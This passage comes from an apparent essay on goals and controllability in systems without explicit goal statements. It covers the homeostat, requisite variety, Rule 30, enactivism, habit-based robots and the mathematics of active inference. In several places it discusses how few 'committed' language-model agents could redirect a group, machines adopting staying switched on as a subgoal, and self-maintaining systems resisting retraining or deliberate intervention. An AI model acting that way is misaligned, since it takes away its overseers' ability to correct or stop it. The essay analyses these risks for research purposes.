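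Once a group had settled on one letter, the experimenters introduced committed agents that always used the other. If their share of the group passed a threshold, all the other agents switched to that letter. The threshold ranged from 2 percent with Llama 3, or one agent in a group of 48, to 67 percent, a majority, with Llama 2. Earlier experiments with people had found a threshold of about 25 percent. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents.

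An operator or an attacker could use a few committed agents to redirect a group. The percentages are weak evidence about real deployments, because the letters had no meaning, the agents met at random, and all the agents in a group ran the same model. But Ashery and colleagues seem right that developers should test alignment in groups as well as in single models.

### A machine that rewires itself

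The e-pucks followed fixed rules, but the homeostat, a machine built by the British psychiatrist Ross Ashby in the 1940s, changed its own rules. *Design for a Brain* (Ashby, 1952) describes its four connected units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. Each unit sends the other three a current proportional to how far its magnet has swung from the center, and this current pushes their magnets. A unit's settings determine how strongly an incoming current pushes its magnet and in which direction. With some settings, all four magnets return to the center after a disturbance, while with others the pushes reinforce each other and the magnets swing away faster and faster.

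Each unit takes its settings from a rotary switch with 25 positions, which Ashby filled with values from a table of random numbers. When a unit's magnet swings about 45 degrees from the center, a relay steps the unit's switch from position to position until the magnet comes back. The four switches have 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations.

In one trial, Ashby set up a single unit of the homeostat to feed its output back to itself, then reversed the connection so that any swing grew larger. The switch moved one step, and the new setting happened to work. After another reversal, three settings failed before a fourth worked. He also joined two magnets with a glass fiber, a change he hadn't thought of when he built the machine. The homeostat became unstable, switched to new settings and settled down. When he removed the fiber, it became unstable again because the new settings depended on the fiber.

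The homeostat has at most an implicit goal, like a thermostat without a dial, but it can reach the same outcome through many different connections. It does not meet the enactivists' requirement for autonomy, because it does not maintain itself as a living body does. Ashby compared it with an autopilot connected to the wing controls the wrong way round. The autopilot would keep making the plane roll further, but a homeostat would do so only until the roll was large enough to trip its relay, and would then try other connections.

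An observer could predict that the homeostat's magnets would be near the center once it stopped, but not which combination it would stop at. The search is the dangerous part, because a plane that tries random connections in flight may crash before it finds a good one. The search can also take far too long. If half of all settings suit a unit, one unit needs two tries on average, but a hundred units that all have to be right at once need about 2¹⁰⁰.

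### Too few responses

Ashby, who later co-wrote a theorem about regulators and models, also worked out a limit on what any regulator can achieve, the law of requisite variety. Suppose the wind pushes a platform between 1 and 6 centimeters out of place, and a regulator can only pull it back by 1 centimeter or by 4. It can do this:

| Push (cm) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
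| Pull (cm) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Displacement left (cm) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

With two pulls to choose from, the regulator can reduce six possible pushes to three possible results, but no fewer. Different pushes met with the same pull always leave different displacements, so each result can come from at most two pushes, one for each pull. Under this condition, the number of results is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses, here 6 ÷ 2 = 3. A regulator with six different pulls could bring the platform back to zero every time.

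People may still be able to control a machine that has more possible behaviors than they have responses. They can't correct a thousand kinds of mistake one by one with ten buttons, but the law doesn't apply to an off switch, because pressing it has the same result whatever the machine was doing, provided the machine doesn't interfere with the switch. The law also counts results without ranking them, and more than one result may be acceptable. If the platform works well anywhere within 2 centimeters of its place, two pulls are enough.

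### Systems that people can predict only by running them

The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if there is no quicker way to find its result than to go through all the steps. His best-known candidate, Rule 30, is a row of cells that are either white (0) or black (1). A cell becomes black if its left neighbor is black or if at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbor is black, but not if both conditions hold. Starting from one black cell, the first four rows are:

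```
   1
  111
 11001
1101111
```

The middle column begins 1, 1, 0, 1 and continues without any obvious pattern. Wolfram conjectured that finding the value of a cell far down this column takes about as much work as computing the rows above it.

Other aspects of Rule 30's behavior are easy to predict. Black can spread by at most one cell per step in each direction, so a cell 200 places from the starting cell stays white for at least 199 steps. Three white cells always produce a white one, so turning every cell white stops the pattern permanently. An operator could therefore limit and stop the system without being able to predict it in detail.

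Running a system is also a good way to predict its behavior if the trial is harmless and resembles the real use. Ashery and colleagues found the bias in their groups this way. Trials work less well for an AI system that will meet people and situations the trial left out.

### Adaptability at the price of command

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, celebrated systems without a controller in his book *Out of Control* (1994). He compared Rodney Brooks's robots to a market, where people respond to prices and nobody directs the whole. Kelly thought that such systems adapt well and survive damage, but that people who want these benefits have to give up command and guide the systems as a shepherd guides a flock. For jobs that require tight control, he recommended more conventional machinery.

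A person can guide the e-pucks much as a shepherd guides a flock, leading them with a lamp but unable to send them to a place by naming it. Giving up command does not automatically make a swarm resilient, since one robot with dead motors made the swarm take more than two and a half times as long to move on. Adaptability does not always require giving up command, either. Alfred, the contest robot with three layers of software, reacted quickly to obstacles and still had a destination that a person could change.

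### Many weak constraints

Richard Loosemore's *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014) argues that a system of many interacting parts would be safer than one with a stored goal. The paper responds to a scenario in which a superintelligent machine, told to maximize human happiness, puts everyone on a drip of the brain chemical dopamine despite their objections. Loosemore blames designs in which the machine stores goals as statements and picks whichever action scores highest. In his alternative, Swarm Relaxation, a huge number of simple elements adjust to one another to satisfy as many weak constraints as possible, much as in a connectionist network. Motivation works the same way, so no single badly worded goal can cause disaster.

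The benefit can be large. Suppose 101 constraints vote on whether a plan is acceptable, and each is wrong one time in five. If their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong less than once in a billion votes. But if they all learned the same mistake from the same data, the majority will be wrong as often as a single constraint. The letter game shows how this can happen, because a small asymmetry shared by all the agents strongly biased the whole group.

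Loosemore has accepted in online discussion that nobody can prove such a system will behave correctly. He relies instead on experience with about seven billion human beings, whom he counts as working examples. It is hard to push people into absurd behavior with one badly worded instruction, but they can be cruel, and none of them has had the powers of the machine in the scenario.

Loosemore also argues that the machine with the drip is incoherent, because it would know its reasoning is fallible and hear its programmers object, yet act as if its conclusion could not be wrong. He expects a truly intelligent machine to notice this contradiction and redesign itself.

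Critics reply that a system may know what people want without acting on it. Suppose the engineers had added a formula to Shakey's model recording that the operator hated clutter. The goal formula would still not have mentioned clutter, so Shakey would have produced the same plan without making any mistake in reasoning. A planner that knows it is fallible has a reason to check its facts, but not to replace its goal with what its programmers meant.

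This seems to me a sufficient answer to the charge of incoherence.

It is less effective against Swarm Relaxation itself, where the same constraints are supposed to guide both understanding and motivation, so knowledge of what people want would directly affect actions. Experiments are needed to test whether a real network works this way. The rats that kept pressing a lever for pellets they no longer wanted are a reason for caution, because Loosemore's own example of a system of weak constraints is a brain.

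*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* sets a lower bar, requiring only that an AI's motives produce safe behavior on the dangerous inputs it actually meets, whether or not they resemble human ones. It acknowledges that a system with long-term aims might still look for the nearest strategy its constraints allow. More constraints would leave fewer such strategies, but a capable planner might find a remaining one. Swarm Relaxation could make a system steadier but also harder to retarget, since its operators would have no goal statement to read or edit.

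### Bounded alignment

In *Bounded Alignment* (2025), Ali Minai, an engineer at the University of Cincinnati, also expects general intelligence to emerge from many interacting parts, but is much less hopeful about controlling it. Minai argues that people can at best achieve an agent whose behavior is "almost always acceptable" to almost everyone it affects, and that they should expect no more from it than from well-behaved humans and trained animals.

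Minai mainly argues that usefulness conflicts with safety. A useful agent has to act without constant guidance, invent solutions and keep learning, and these abilities would also let it deceive, disobey and do harm. Continued learning could wear away the good behavior its makers trained into it. He therefore concludes that perfect alignment is impossible even in principle.

A system's ability to do harm is weak evidence that it will, just as a cook's ability to poison the customers is weak evidence that the cook will. Minai gives good reasons to doubt that anyone can guarantee the behavior of a system that keeps learning in an open world, but he does not show how much safety people must give up for a given gain in usefulness. He also overstates how much ability a useful machine needs. He writes that even a robot waiter would need all thirteen of the abilities he lists, including imagination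 and introspection, but restaurants already use robots that carry dishes without either.

Minai's definition also puts no limit on how bad the rare failures can be. If an agent behaves unacceptably once in a million interactions, and its copies have a billion interactions a day, there will be a thousand failures a day, which could be anything from rude replies to poisonings. Human misconduct is tolerable partly because one person can usually do only limited harm before others step in. He expects artificial agents to copy themselves easily and outthink people, so humans and pets are a poor guide to how much misbehavior is acceptable.

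To achieve bounded alignment, Minai would teach an agent values in stages from the beginning, as children learn them, and possibly build in permanent features that limit or expose misalignment. He dismisses kill switches as futile, but a built-in limit seems no more likely to last than a built-in off switch. His paper reports no experiments on either approach.

### From a swarm to a single system

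Some of these results apply to any system with many parts, including a single neural network. Tests of the parts can miss a bias in the whole system, and a part that partly fails can do more harm than one that stops working. The homeostat also shows that a machine can correct for changes its builder didn't foresee, even if it stores no description of the outcome.

The ease of stopping these systems is much weaker evidence about whether more capable systems can be controlled. An e-puck has no representation of the swarm's destination or of the person holding the lamp, so it cannot act to keep the swarm on course. The homeostat compensates when someone moves a magnet, but it cannot prepare for being unplugged. A single system with a good model of its surroundings could represent both the plug and the consequences of losing power. Whether it would act to prevent that loss depends on how it chooses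 actions, which experiments with e-pucks cannot show.

The language-model agents come closer, since they could reason about a group if told they were in one, but the experimenters deliberately withheld this information. A useful next experiment would be to tell the agents about the group, give one of them a reason to prefer a particular letter, and see whether that agent starts planning to get the whole group to adopt the letter.

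## Enactivism: philosophical argument and simulated agents with habits

Ashby's homeostat stops correcting itself when someone unplugs it, but it stays intact and works again once the power is back. A bacterium falls apart if its chemistry stops. Enactivists think this difference explains why the bacterium has goals of its own and the homeostat has none. If they are right, today's computers have no goals of their own either, and a machine that did have them would not get them from its designers.

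### A cell that keeps making itself

Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch introduced the enactive approach in *The Embodied Mind* (1991), which treated perception as something an organism does by exploring its surroundings. The approach drew on biology from the 1970s, when Varela and Humberto Maturana, both Chilean biologists, coined the word autopoiesis, or self-production, for the way a living cell continually produces the parts that make it up. In *Enactive artificial intelligence* (2009), Froese and Ziemke derived requirements for AI from this biology.

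A model by Paul Bourgine and John Stewart, which Froese and Ziemke describe, needs only four chemicals. Chemical A drifts into a hollow sphere from outside. The sphere's wall is made of C, which helps pairs of A molecules inside combine into B. C slowly decays into D, which drifts away and leaves a hole. When a B molecule runs into the hole, it turns into C and repairs the wall. The wall would crumble without these repairs, and B would then escape.

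In the enactive sense, a system is autonomous if its processes depend on each other in a loop, together form a distinct unit, and are always at risk of stopping. This is much more demanding than the engineer's sense of "autonomous", which only requires a robot to work without supervision. Cells qualify through their chemical processes, and Varela thought that nervous systems and even societies could qualify too.

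Autonomy alone provides a crude standard, by which anything that doesn't destroy the system is equally good. Ezequiel Di Paolo therefore added adaptivity, the ability to detect when conditions are nearing the limit of what the system can survive and to respond. A system with both properties is capable of sense-making, which means treating things as better or worse according to what it needs to continue. For example, a bacterium swims towards more sugar, which is good for it because of how the bacterium's chemistry works.

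The bacterium contains no statement that it should survive, so survival is at most an implicit goal. Survival also can't be replaced with another goal, the way Shakey's operator could replace one formula with another and still have the same robot. Bourgine and Stewart imagined a robot that has to keep moving around a table without falling off, and they were willing to call it cognitive. Froese and Ziemke reply that an experimenter could add a rule that the robot must stay on one half of the table. Crossing the middle would then count as a failure, but it would make no difference to the robot. For a similar reason, they would not call Brooks's robots fully enactive, although *The Embodied Mind* had used them as an example.

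### Nothing at stake

The argument that computers have no goals of their own goes roughly like this:

1. A system has goals of its own only if some outcomes are better or worse for the system itself.
2. Outcomes are better or worse for a system only if it has to keep acting in order to exist.
3. Today's computers and robots exist whether or not they are doing anything.
4. Therefore, today's computers and robots have no goals of their own.

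Premise 3 is hard to dispute. Even EcoBot-II, a robot powered by microbes that digested matter such as food scraps, would have remained the same robot after its microbes starved. Premise 2, which comes from the philosopher Hans Jonas, is much less secure. Froese and Ziemke concede that it doesn't follow by logical necessity and ask readers to judge it by the coherence of the theory it supports. They also note that mainstream biology doesn't distinguish between the apparent purposes of organisms and those of feedback devices in this way.

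Johannes Jaeger's *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing how organisms and algorithms are organized. Jaeger considers the architecture of current AI "too flat" for the circular, many-leveled organization that natural agency requires, however large the models become, and would drop the term "AI agent". Jaeger, Andrea Roli and Stuart Kauffman argued in 2022 that nobody can list all the possible uses of an object in advance, so an algorithm cannot deal with new uses as organisms do. It seems true that no such list could be complete, but a program doesn't need one to find a new use, just as a chess program doesn't need a list of all possible games to find a new move.

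Suppose the argument succeeds anyway. It would be reassuring about control only with a further premise:

5. A system with no goals of its own will not persistently do things that its operators don't want.

Jonas's own example counts against this. He argued that a target-seeking torpedo has no self for which anything could matter. Yet the torpedo turns when its target turns, so by the definition used here it is goal-directed in at least this respect. It will also sink a friendly ship if its sensors lock on to one. In *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?*, Müller (2007) draws a related distinction, finding Brooks's approach promising for intelligent agents but not for conscious ones.

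An enactivist could answer that a torpedo won't try to preserve itself. That is true, but the reason is that a torpedo can't work out what would stop it, not that it lacks concern. A machine that plans could adopt staying switched on as one of Hinton's subgoals even if its existence didn't matter to it. It would need a task, a model of the world and some means of acting, none of which appears in premise 2.

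The argument is therefore about what should count as a machine's own goal, which may matter a great deal for whether people can wrong a machine or hold it responsible. But it can't be used to predict what the machine will do, because two machines could behave identically even if something is at stake for only one of them.

### A machine that sets its own norms

Froese and Ziemke wanted scientists to build systems that do meet the enactive conditions, as models for understanding life. Their proposal has a consequence for control that they do not discuss:

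1. A machine has goals of its own only if it produces and maintains its own identity.
2. What is good or bad for such a machine depends on what it needs to maintain that identity.
3. If designers specified the identity directly, the resulting norms would be theirs and not the machine's.
4. Therefore, designers of such a machine can set up the conditions in which it forms, but cannot dictate its norms.

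Froese and Ziemke require that the designer have "no direct influence at all". They think this rules out both ordinary engineering and artificial evolution, since even an evolutionary program starts with individuals that somebody has specified. The designer can only create an environment in which an agent will form by itself and then, with luck, behave as desired. They call this the hard problem of enactive AI.

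Indirect influence can still be quite precise. In a simulation by Takashi Ikegami and Keisuke Suzuki, a self-producing cell in a two-dimensional world became able to move after they added three rules that let pieces of its membrane slide, join and drop out. The experimenters set no destination, but the cell drifted towards wherever its raw material was more plentiful. It did this without sensors, because its membrane broke and healed more often on the side facing away from the supply. The experimenters could make the cell rounder by raising the rate at which pieces dropped out, and rounder cells moved up the gradient faster.

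Farmers have a similar influence over sheepdogs. A sheepdog maintains its own body and has its own likes and dislikes, but centuries of breeding have made many sheepdogs keen to herd. So the conclusion is best read as a claim that people could shape such a machine's norms, perhaps strongly, but could not replace them by typing a command.

Stopping the machine might be the larger problem. Froese and Ziemke expect a self-maintaining system to be unusually robust, because it would protect its whole organization, including the mechanisms that protect it. They count this as a practical advantage, but it could be a disadvantage for an operator, since a system that corrects any disturbance to itself might also correct the ones people caused on purpose.

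A simulation by Di Paolo is a small example of this. He evolved robots to approach lights and to keep the firing rate of each artificial neuron within fixed limits. When a neuron's firing rate went outside its limits, the strength of its incoming connections changed. When Di Paolo swapped a robot's left and right light sensors, it steered away from the lights, which pushed its neurons outside their limits. The connections kept changing, and eventually some robots approached the lights again. If someone had swapped the sensors to keep those robots away from the lights, the intervention would eventually have failed.

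Di Paolo had set the limits on the neurons, so these robots still had no norms of their own in the enactive sense. Froese and Ziemke add that the link between calm neurons and approaching the light was largely arbitrary, and that a network could also settle while the robot avoided lights. As of 2009, they knew of no artificial system that both produced itself and regulated its own interactions with its surroundings. The claim that designers could not dictate to such a machine therefore rests on argument and on models of its separate parts.

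### Habits that keep themselves going

Some enactivists think that habits, like metabolism, can maintain themselves. Performing a habit makes it more likely to happen again, and a habit fades without practice. *Agency From a Radical Embodied Standpoint* describes how preserving habits can become a source of norms beyond staying alive. A smoker's habit, for instance, can persist at the expense of the smoker's health.

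Egbert and Barandiaran (2014) modeled this idea on a computer in *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior*. Their controller records what the robot senses, how its motors are running, and how the motor activity changes next. When the robot is later in a similar state, the record biases the robot toward a similar change. Each repetition strengthens the record, so some movements become self-sustaining, even though the controller contains no reward or description of an outcome.

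In *Goal Oriented Behavior With a Habit-Based Adaptive Sensorimotor Map Network*, Woolford and Egbert (2022) gave a simulated robot a more elaborate version of this controller. Ten times a second, the controller searches the robot's history for the moment most like the present, comparing both the robot's state and the direction from which it reached that state. It then averages two possible changes to the motor setting: the change the robot made at that earlier moment, and the change that would bring the motor to the same setting as then.

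Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the motor setting was 0.6 in the remembered moment and then rose to 0.7. The setting is now 0.5. Adding 0.1 would repeat the change, and adding 0.2 would reach 0.7 again. The controller adds 0.15, halfway between the two. If it finds no similar moment, it makes a random change, so a new robot moves at random.

The robot could move left and right and had seven sensors pointing upwards. Circles and diamonds fell towards it one at a time, and the experimenters wanted it to catch the circles and avoid the diamonds. They gave it no score for doing so, but they varied the height at which the next object appeared. This was 100 units up after a caught circle or an avoided diamond, and 300 units up after a missed circle or a caught diamond. Objects that started at 300 units took much longer to come into view.

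This delay mattered because the controller had five units that were active in turn, each covering a stage such as following a falling object or waiting for the next one after a catch. If a stage ended in one of its usual ways, the controller marked the previous stage's movements as reinforced. If the stage went wrong, the controller marked the movements of both stages as inhibited and favored other memories from then on. A long wait after a missed circle disrupted the usual sequence, so the movements that had led to the miss lost their influence.

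In 64 runs, the average robot changed as follows:

| | First 20 objects of each shape | Last 20 of at least 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Circles caught | 37% | 97% |
| Diamonds avoided | 76% | 99% |

The robots avoided most diamonds from the start because it is easy to miss something by accident. Many of them developed a similar technique, which nobody had specified. They moved to about the same position relative to each object and swept their sensors across it before moving toward it or away. In another 64 runs, the experimenters swapped the consequences for the two shapes, and the robots learned to catch diamonds and avoid circles.

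It is debatable whether the robot really had no reward. Each movement is marked 1 or 0, and the mark works much like a reward. Unusually, the controller produces the mark by checking whether its own routine continued, without measuring success at catching circles. Woolford and Egbert accept that the mark served much the same function here as an outside training signal, because they had built the network and the world so that only catching circles and avoiding diamonds would keep the routine going. They had also fixed the sensor readings that ended each stage. For example, a reading of at least 0.98 on the middle sensor meant that an object had hit the robot. Those ranges are readable and help determine which movements survive, so they come close to being explicit subgoals, though none is defined in terms of circles.

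### What an operator could adjust

The trained robot passes part of the test of moving the outcome. When circles fell from different positions and at different speeds, it steered to wherever they were coming down, but it was never tested with an obstacle in its way.

The robot would almost certainly fail the devaluation test, as did the rats whose lever-pressing had become a habit. Suppose the experimenters made caught circles return late for a robot that had learned to catch them. To pass, the robot would have to stop catching circles before it experienced the delay. But it stores only movements and their marks, with no expectation about what a catch leads to, so it would keep catching circles until enough of those movements had lost their marks. The robots that learned to catch diamonds had started from nothing under the swapped rules, so they had no earlier habit to drop.

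Editing the robot's internal state should work to some extent. An engineer could change the marks on all the movements that ended in a catch, and the robot would have to do something else, but the engineer couldn't tell from the marks what that would be. The engineer could also redesign the stages, which is closer to rebuilding the controller than to retargeting it.

The easier way to redirect such a robot is to change how the world responds to it. This takes time, since the robots needed up to 200 objects of each shape to get above 90 percent. Choosing a sensor also rules out some habits in advance. In *Using enactive robotics to think outside of the problem-solving box*, simulated robots with vision formed different kinds of self-sustaining habits from robots with hearing. Preventing a behavior might also end it eventually, because the 2022 controller discards its oldest memories to make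 room for new ones. All of these methods resemble training an animal, and none would let an operator tell the robot to leave the circles alone and have it obey at once.

The experiment shows that a system can learn to treat two shapes differently without a reward for the task or a statement of it. It is much weaker evidence about how habits would form in a robot whose designers hadn't arranged everything around one routine. In 16 runs with only diamonds, the robot usually kept moving at full speed in one direction.

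### The argument over language models

If habits can give a system norms of its own, metabolism isn't strictly necessary, and it becomes harder to rule out software by definition. Barandiaran, who helped create the first habit model, is one of the enactivists who have looked most closely at language models. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) judge systems like ChatGPT by three conditions that Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde proposed in 2009.

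An agent must be an individual that produces or sustains itself. A language model does neither, since people build and maintain it, and using it leaves its weights unchanged. An agent must also have norms that arise from its own need to continue. A language model's standards come from the error measure and human ratings used to train it, and it has nothing at stake when its answers are bad. Finally, an agent must be the source of its interactions with the world, while a language model runs only when prompted.

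Barandiaran and Almendros qualify this last conclusion. A model's earlier output is fed back to it as input while it writes, and developers can add memory, planning, self-criticism and tools, so the system can increasingly steer itself. They still conclude that the system isn't an autonomous agent. They call it "a library-that-talks" and argue that its output has the structure of purposeful behavior because people with purposes wrote its training texts.

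They also present the opposing, computational view of the mind, which holds that what matters is whether internal states represent the world and support the right inferences. A person who reads a forecast of rain takes an umbrella without seeing any rain, and a language model can conclude from the same text that an umbrella is needed. The philosopher Luciano Floridi takes a middle position, crediting such systems with agency but not intelligence.

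Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, separate two questions that the word "norms" runs together: whether a system evaluates its own behavior, and who sets the standard. Their answers for several kinds of AI are roughly these:

| Kind of system | Does it evaluate its behavior as it acts? | Who sets the standard? |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning and language models | No | People, through the training data |
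| Symbolic planners | Only by checking whether stated conditions hold | People, through the goal |
| Feedback controllers | Yes, by the present distance from a target | People, through the target |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes, by results over time | People, through the reward |

Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, which does best in this comparison. The entry for language models also looks out of date. Developers now also train many of them with reinforcement learning, and models trained to reason often correct earlier steps without being asked. By Rafiee and Sutton's own criteria, such models belong at least partly in the bottom row. The right-hand column is harder to challenge. Rafiee and Sutton argue that even methods that reward a system for its own curiosity or learning progress fall short of full enactive autonomy, because the standard still doesn't arise from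 the system's own organization.

Another objection is about understanding. Rafiee and Sutton borrow an example from Mariel Goddu, Alva Noë and Evan Thompson, in which a system has learned from data that traffic lights go from green to yellow to red. It can predict the next color but hasn't learned how to make the light change or what to do when the light breaks. This criticism is fair for a system that only watches, but weaker for a language model with tools, which can try something, read the error message and try something else.

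Language-model agents can now often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, yet they have come no closer to maintaining themselves. The enactive conditions therefore don't measure how much a system can do. Barandiaran and Almendros would probably agree, since they warn against thinking that the risks of language models would mostly disappear if people stopped believing the hype. They say this view overlooks what the models can really do.

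The enactive conditions may become more relevant to control if engineers try to meet them. Rafiee and Sutton recommend bringing more enactive ideas into AI, and they leave open whether a machine would maintain its battery, its hardware or the skills it has learned. People could still change the program of a robot that only kept its battery charged, but a robot that worked to preserve its learned skills might resist retraining.

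## Active inference: the mathematics of goals written as predictions

The robot that learned to catch circles stored its past movements but had no expectation about what a catch would lead to. Predictive processing starts from expectations. It explains perception through prediction error, the difference between what the brain expected and what the senses detect. Active inference extends this theory to action, and Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, worked out much of its mathematics. He has argued since at least 2009 that an active inference system needs no reward or cost function, meaning a formula that scores outcomes as good or bad. A very small example is enough to check this claim by hand.

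### Changing a belief or changing the world

Suppose a cleaning robot has a charging dock and a light that usually comes on when the robot is docked. Let *s* be the state of the world (docked or not) and *o* the observation (light on or off). The robot's model consists of P(s), the probability of each state before the robot checks the light, and P(o | s), the probability of each observation in a given state. In this example, P(s) is 0.5 for each state, and the light comes on with probability 0.9 when the robot is docked and 0.2 when it is not.

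Now the light is on. The model gave this observation a probability of P(o) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. The observation's surprise is −ln P(o) = 0.60. In this theory, surprise measures only how improbable an observation was under the model.

A model with many possible states would take too long to add up P(o), so active inference uses a substitute, the variational free energy:

F = Σ Q(s) · ln[Q(s) / P(o, s)], summed over all states

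Q(s) is the probability the robot currently assigns to each state, and P(o, s) is P(s) × P(o | s). If the robot still assigns each state a probability of 0.5 after the light comes on, F is 0.86. Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on evidence, raises the probability of being docked to 0.82, and F falls to 0.60. F can never be lower than the surprise, and the two are equal when Q is the distribution Bayes' rule gives. On this account, perception means lowering F by changing Q. Once Q matches that distribution, the robot can lower F further only by acting to get a different observation.

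This scheme can represent a goal as a strong expectation. Suppose P(docked) is 0.9 instead of 0.5. A dark light now has a surprise of 1.77 and a lit one has 0.19, so the robot can lower its free energy by driving to the dock. But the higher prior also distorts the robot's estimate of whether it is docked. If the prior were 0.5, seeing a dark light would lower the probability of being docked to 0.11. With a prior of 0.9, the probability falls only to 0.53, so the robot infers that it is probably docked already.

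### Risk and ambiguity

Later versions of the theory avoid much of this trouble by keeping the preference apart from the belief when the agent plans. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, set out the quantity that such an agent minimizes, the expected free energy of an action *a*:

G(a) = Σ Q(s | a) · ln[Q(s | a) / C(s)] + Σ Q(s | a) · H[P(o | s)]

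- Q(s | a) is the probability of each future state if the agent takes the action.
- C(s) is the prior preference, the probability the agent assigns in advance to each state it is built to bring about. (Other versions define it over observations.)
- H[P(o | s)] is the entropy of the observations in a state, which measures how unpredictable they are.

The first sum is the risk. It is zero when the predicted states have the preferred probabilities and grows as the difference between the predicted and preferred probabilities increases. The second sum is the ambiguity. A sensor that is equally likely to read on or off in some place has an entropy of 0.69 there, while one that always gives the same reading has an entropy of zero. An agent that minimizes ambiguity therefore tends to avoid places where its sensors provide little information.

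Suppose the robot's sensors are now perfect, so ambiguity is zero and only risk counts. Action A docks the robot with probability 0.8, and action B with probability 0.3. If C gives being docked a probability of 0.9, the risk of A is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.04. The other cases work the same way:

| Preference for being docked | Risk of action A | Risk of action B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
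| 0.9 | 0.04 | 1.03 | A |
| 0.1 | 1.36 | 0.15 | B |

### Has the goal gone?

Only one number differs between the two rows, but changing it reverses the robot's choice, even though the robot has learned nothing new about what its actions do. Similarly, the rats pressed less for a food when they had just eaten their fill of it. The number is an explicit goal by the definition used here, because it is separate from the rest of the model, a person can read it, and the robot uses it to choose actions.

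Proponents of active inference say they can do without reward, but they still acknowledge a goal. In *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009) wrote that they did not need reward, value or utility. They tested this on a standard problem in which a car has to park partway up a hill that is too steep for its engine, so it must first drive away from the parking place and up the opposite slope to gain speed. Friston, Adams and Montague (2012) returned to this problem in *What is value*, with a model of 1,024 combinations of position and velocity. A list of numbers named **c** gives the probability of each combination at the end of the trip, and under it the car ends at the parking place with zero velocity. Friston, Adams and Montague say that this list specifies the goal.

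They object that the usual explanation is circular, because it defines optimal behavior as whatever maximizes value and value as whatever optimal behavior maximizes. Prior beliefs, they argue, can be explained separately, by learning or evolution. They also cite the complete class theorem from statistics, which applies to a decision rule if no other rule does at least as well in every situation and better in some. Any such rule is optimal for at least one pair of prior beliefs and cost function, and often for several. The same behavior can therefore come from a goal in the costs or a goal in the beliefs. This justifies moving the goal from the costs to the beliefs, but it gives no reason to think the goal disappears.

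Friston, Adams and Montague add that prior beliefs can specify some behavior that no value function can, such as the circling movements in walking and writing. If each state has a fixed value, going around a loop returns the system to the value it started with, so nothing favors going around. This is true if values are attached only to positions, but Da Costa and colleagues note that the current state can be defined to include the previous state and action. A reward based on this larger state can favor one direction around the loop.

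The 2012 paper also describes a version in which the goal is harder to see. The agent does not represent its future actions. It expects each state to follow the last as it would under the best possible behavior, and it acts to make this true. Its goal is implicit because the destination is spread over the whole table of expected transitions. But someone must first work out the best behavior to fill in the table, and would have to do so again to send the agent elsewhere.

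Recent work still describes preferences both ways. *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) says that active inference requires no explicit reward function, a few lines after explaining prior preferences as "goals". Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) say more bluntly in *Prior preferences in active inference agents* that somebody has to specify the preference, and that this "effectively corresponds to the design of a reward function".

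Active inference therefore seems to rename the goal more than remove it, at least in agents that plan. Its practical advantage is that the preference C remains in the agent while it runs, so an operator can read and change it, whereas a system no longer needs a reward once it is trained.

### When a preference works like a reward

Da Costa and colleagues turn any reward R(s) into a preference C(s) by making C(s) proportional to exp(β · R(s)), where β sets how strongly the reward counts. If being docked has a reward of 1 and not being docked has a reward of 0, a preference of 0.9 for being docked corresponds to a β of about 2.2.

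Even so, the agent may not maximize reward. If the example had a third action that docked the robot with certainty, a reward-maximizing robot would take it. But that action's risk is ln(1/0.9) = 0.105, which is worse than the 0.04 of action A, so the active inference robot prefers an action that fails one time in five. Risk measures a distance between probabilities, and by that measure 0.8 is closer to 0.9 than 1 is. An operator who typed 0.9 to mean "dock if you possibly can" would not get that behavior. The robot would prefer certain docking to action A only if the preference were above about 0.924.

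Da Costa and colleagues prove that the two approaches agree in the limit as β goes to infinity, where the agent prefers only the states with the highest reward. The result also requires that the agent know how its actions change the world and that its inferences be exact. If several courses of action are equally rewarding, the agent takes the one that leaves its future states most varied, which Da Costa and colleagues describe as keeping its options open.

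Under these conditions, the standard scheme is guaranteed to choose the best action only when it plans one step ahead. It scores sequences of actions that are fixed in advance. Suppose a robot can use a dock that works 70 percent of the time, or take a hallway to two others, only one of which will be free. It will find out which one when it reaches the hallway. The fixed plans "hallway, then left" and "hallway, then right" each succeed half the time, so if the preference for docking is strong enough, the standard scheme picks the 70 percent dock. A newer scheme, sophisticated inference, works backwards from the end and assumes that the agent will choose well at each later step, so it rates the hallway at 100 percent. Da Costa and colleagues prove that this scheme finds the best action over any finite number of steps.

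Active inference is also closely related to a machine learning method called control as inference, which adds a variable to the model meaning "this step went as well as possible" and computes which actions are likely if that is true. Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020) show in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* that the two differ mainly in where they encode the goal. Control as inference encodes it in the extra variable and leaves the model of the world unbiased. Active inference, as they formulate it, biases the model towards predicting the preferred observations. This also draws the agent to actions that will teach it something, whereas control as inference explores only at random.

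An operator has reason to prefer the unbiased model, because a machine that predicts success too readily makes poor forecasts. The version in Da Costa and colleagues avoids the worst of this bias by computing Q from the true effects of each action and using C only to score the result.

*Active Inference in Robotics and Artificial Agents* (2021) shows that, in one limiting case, an active inference controller is the same as a PI controller, a feedback device engineers have used for a century. A PI controller has a set point, like the temperature chosen on a thermostat, and corrects both the present error and the error built up over time.

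### A readable goal and some wrong turns

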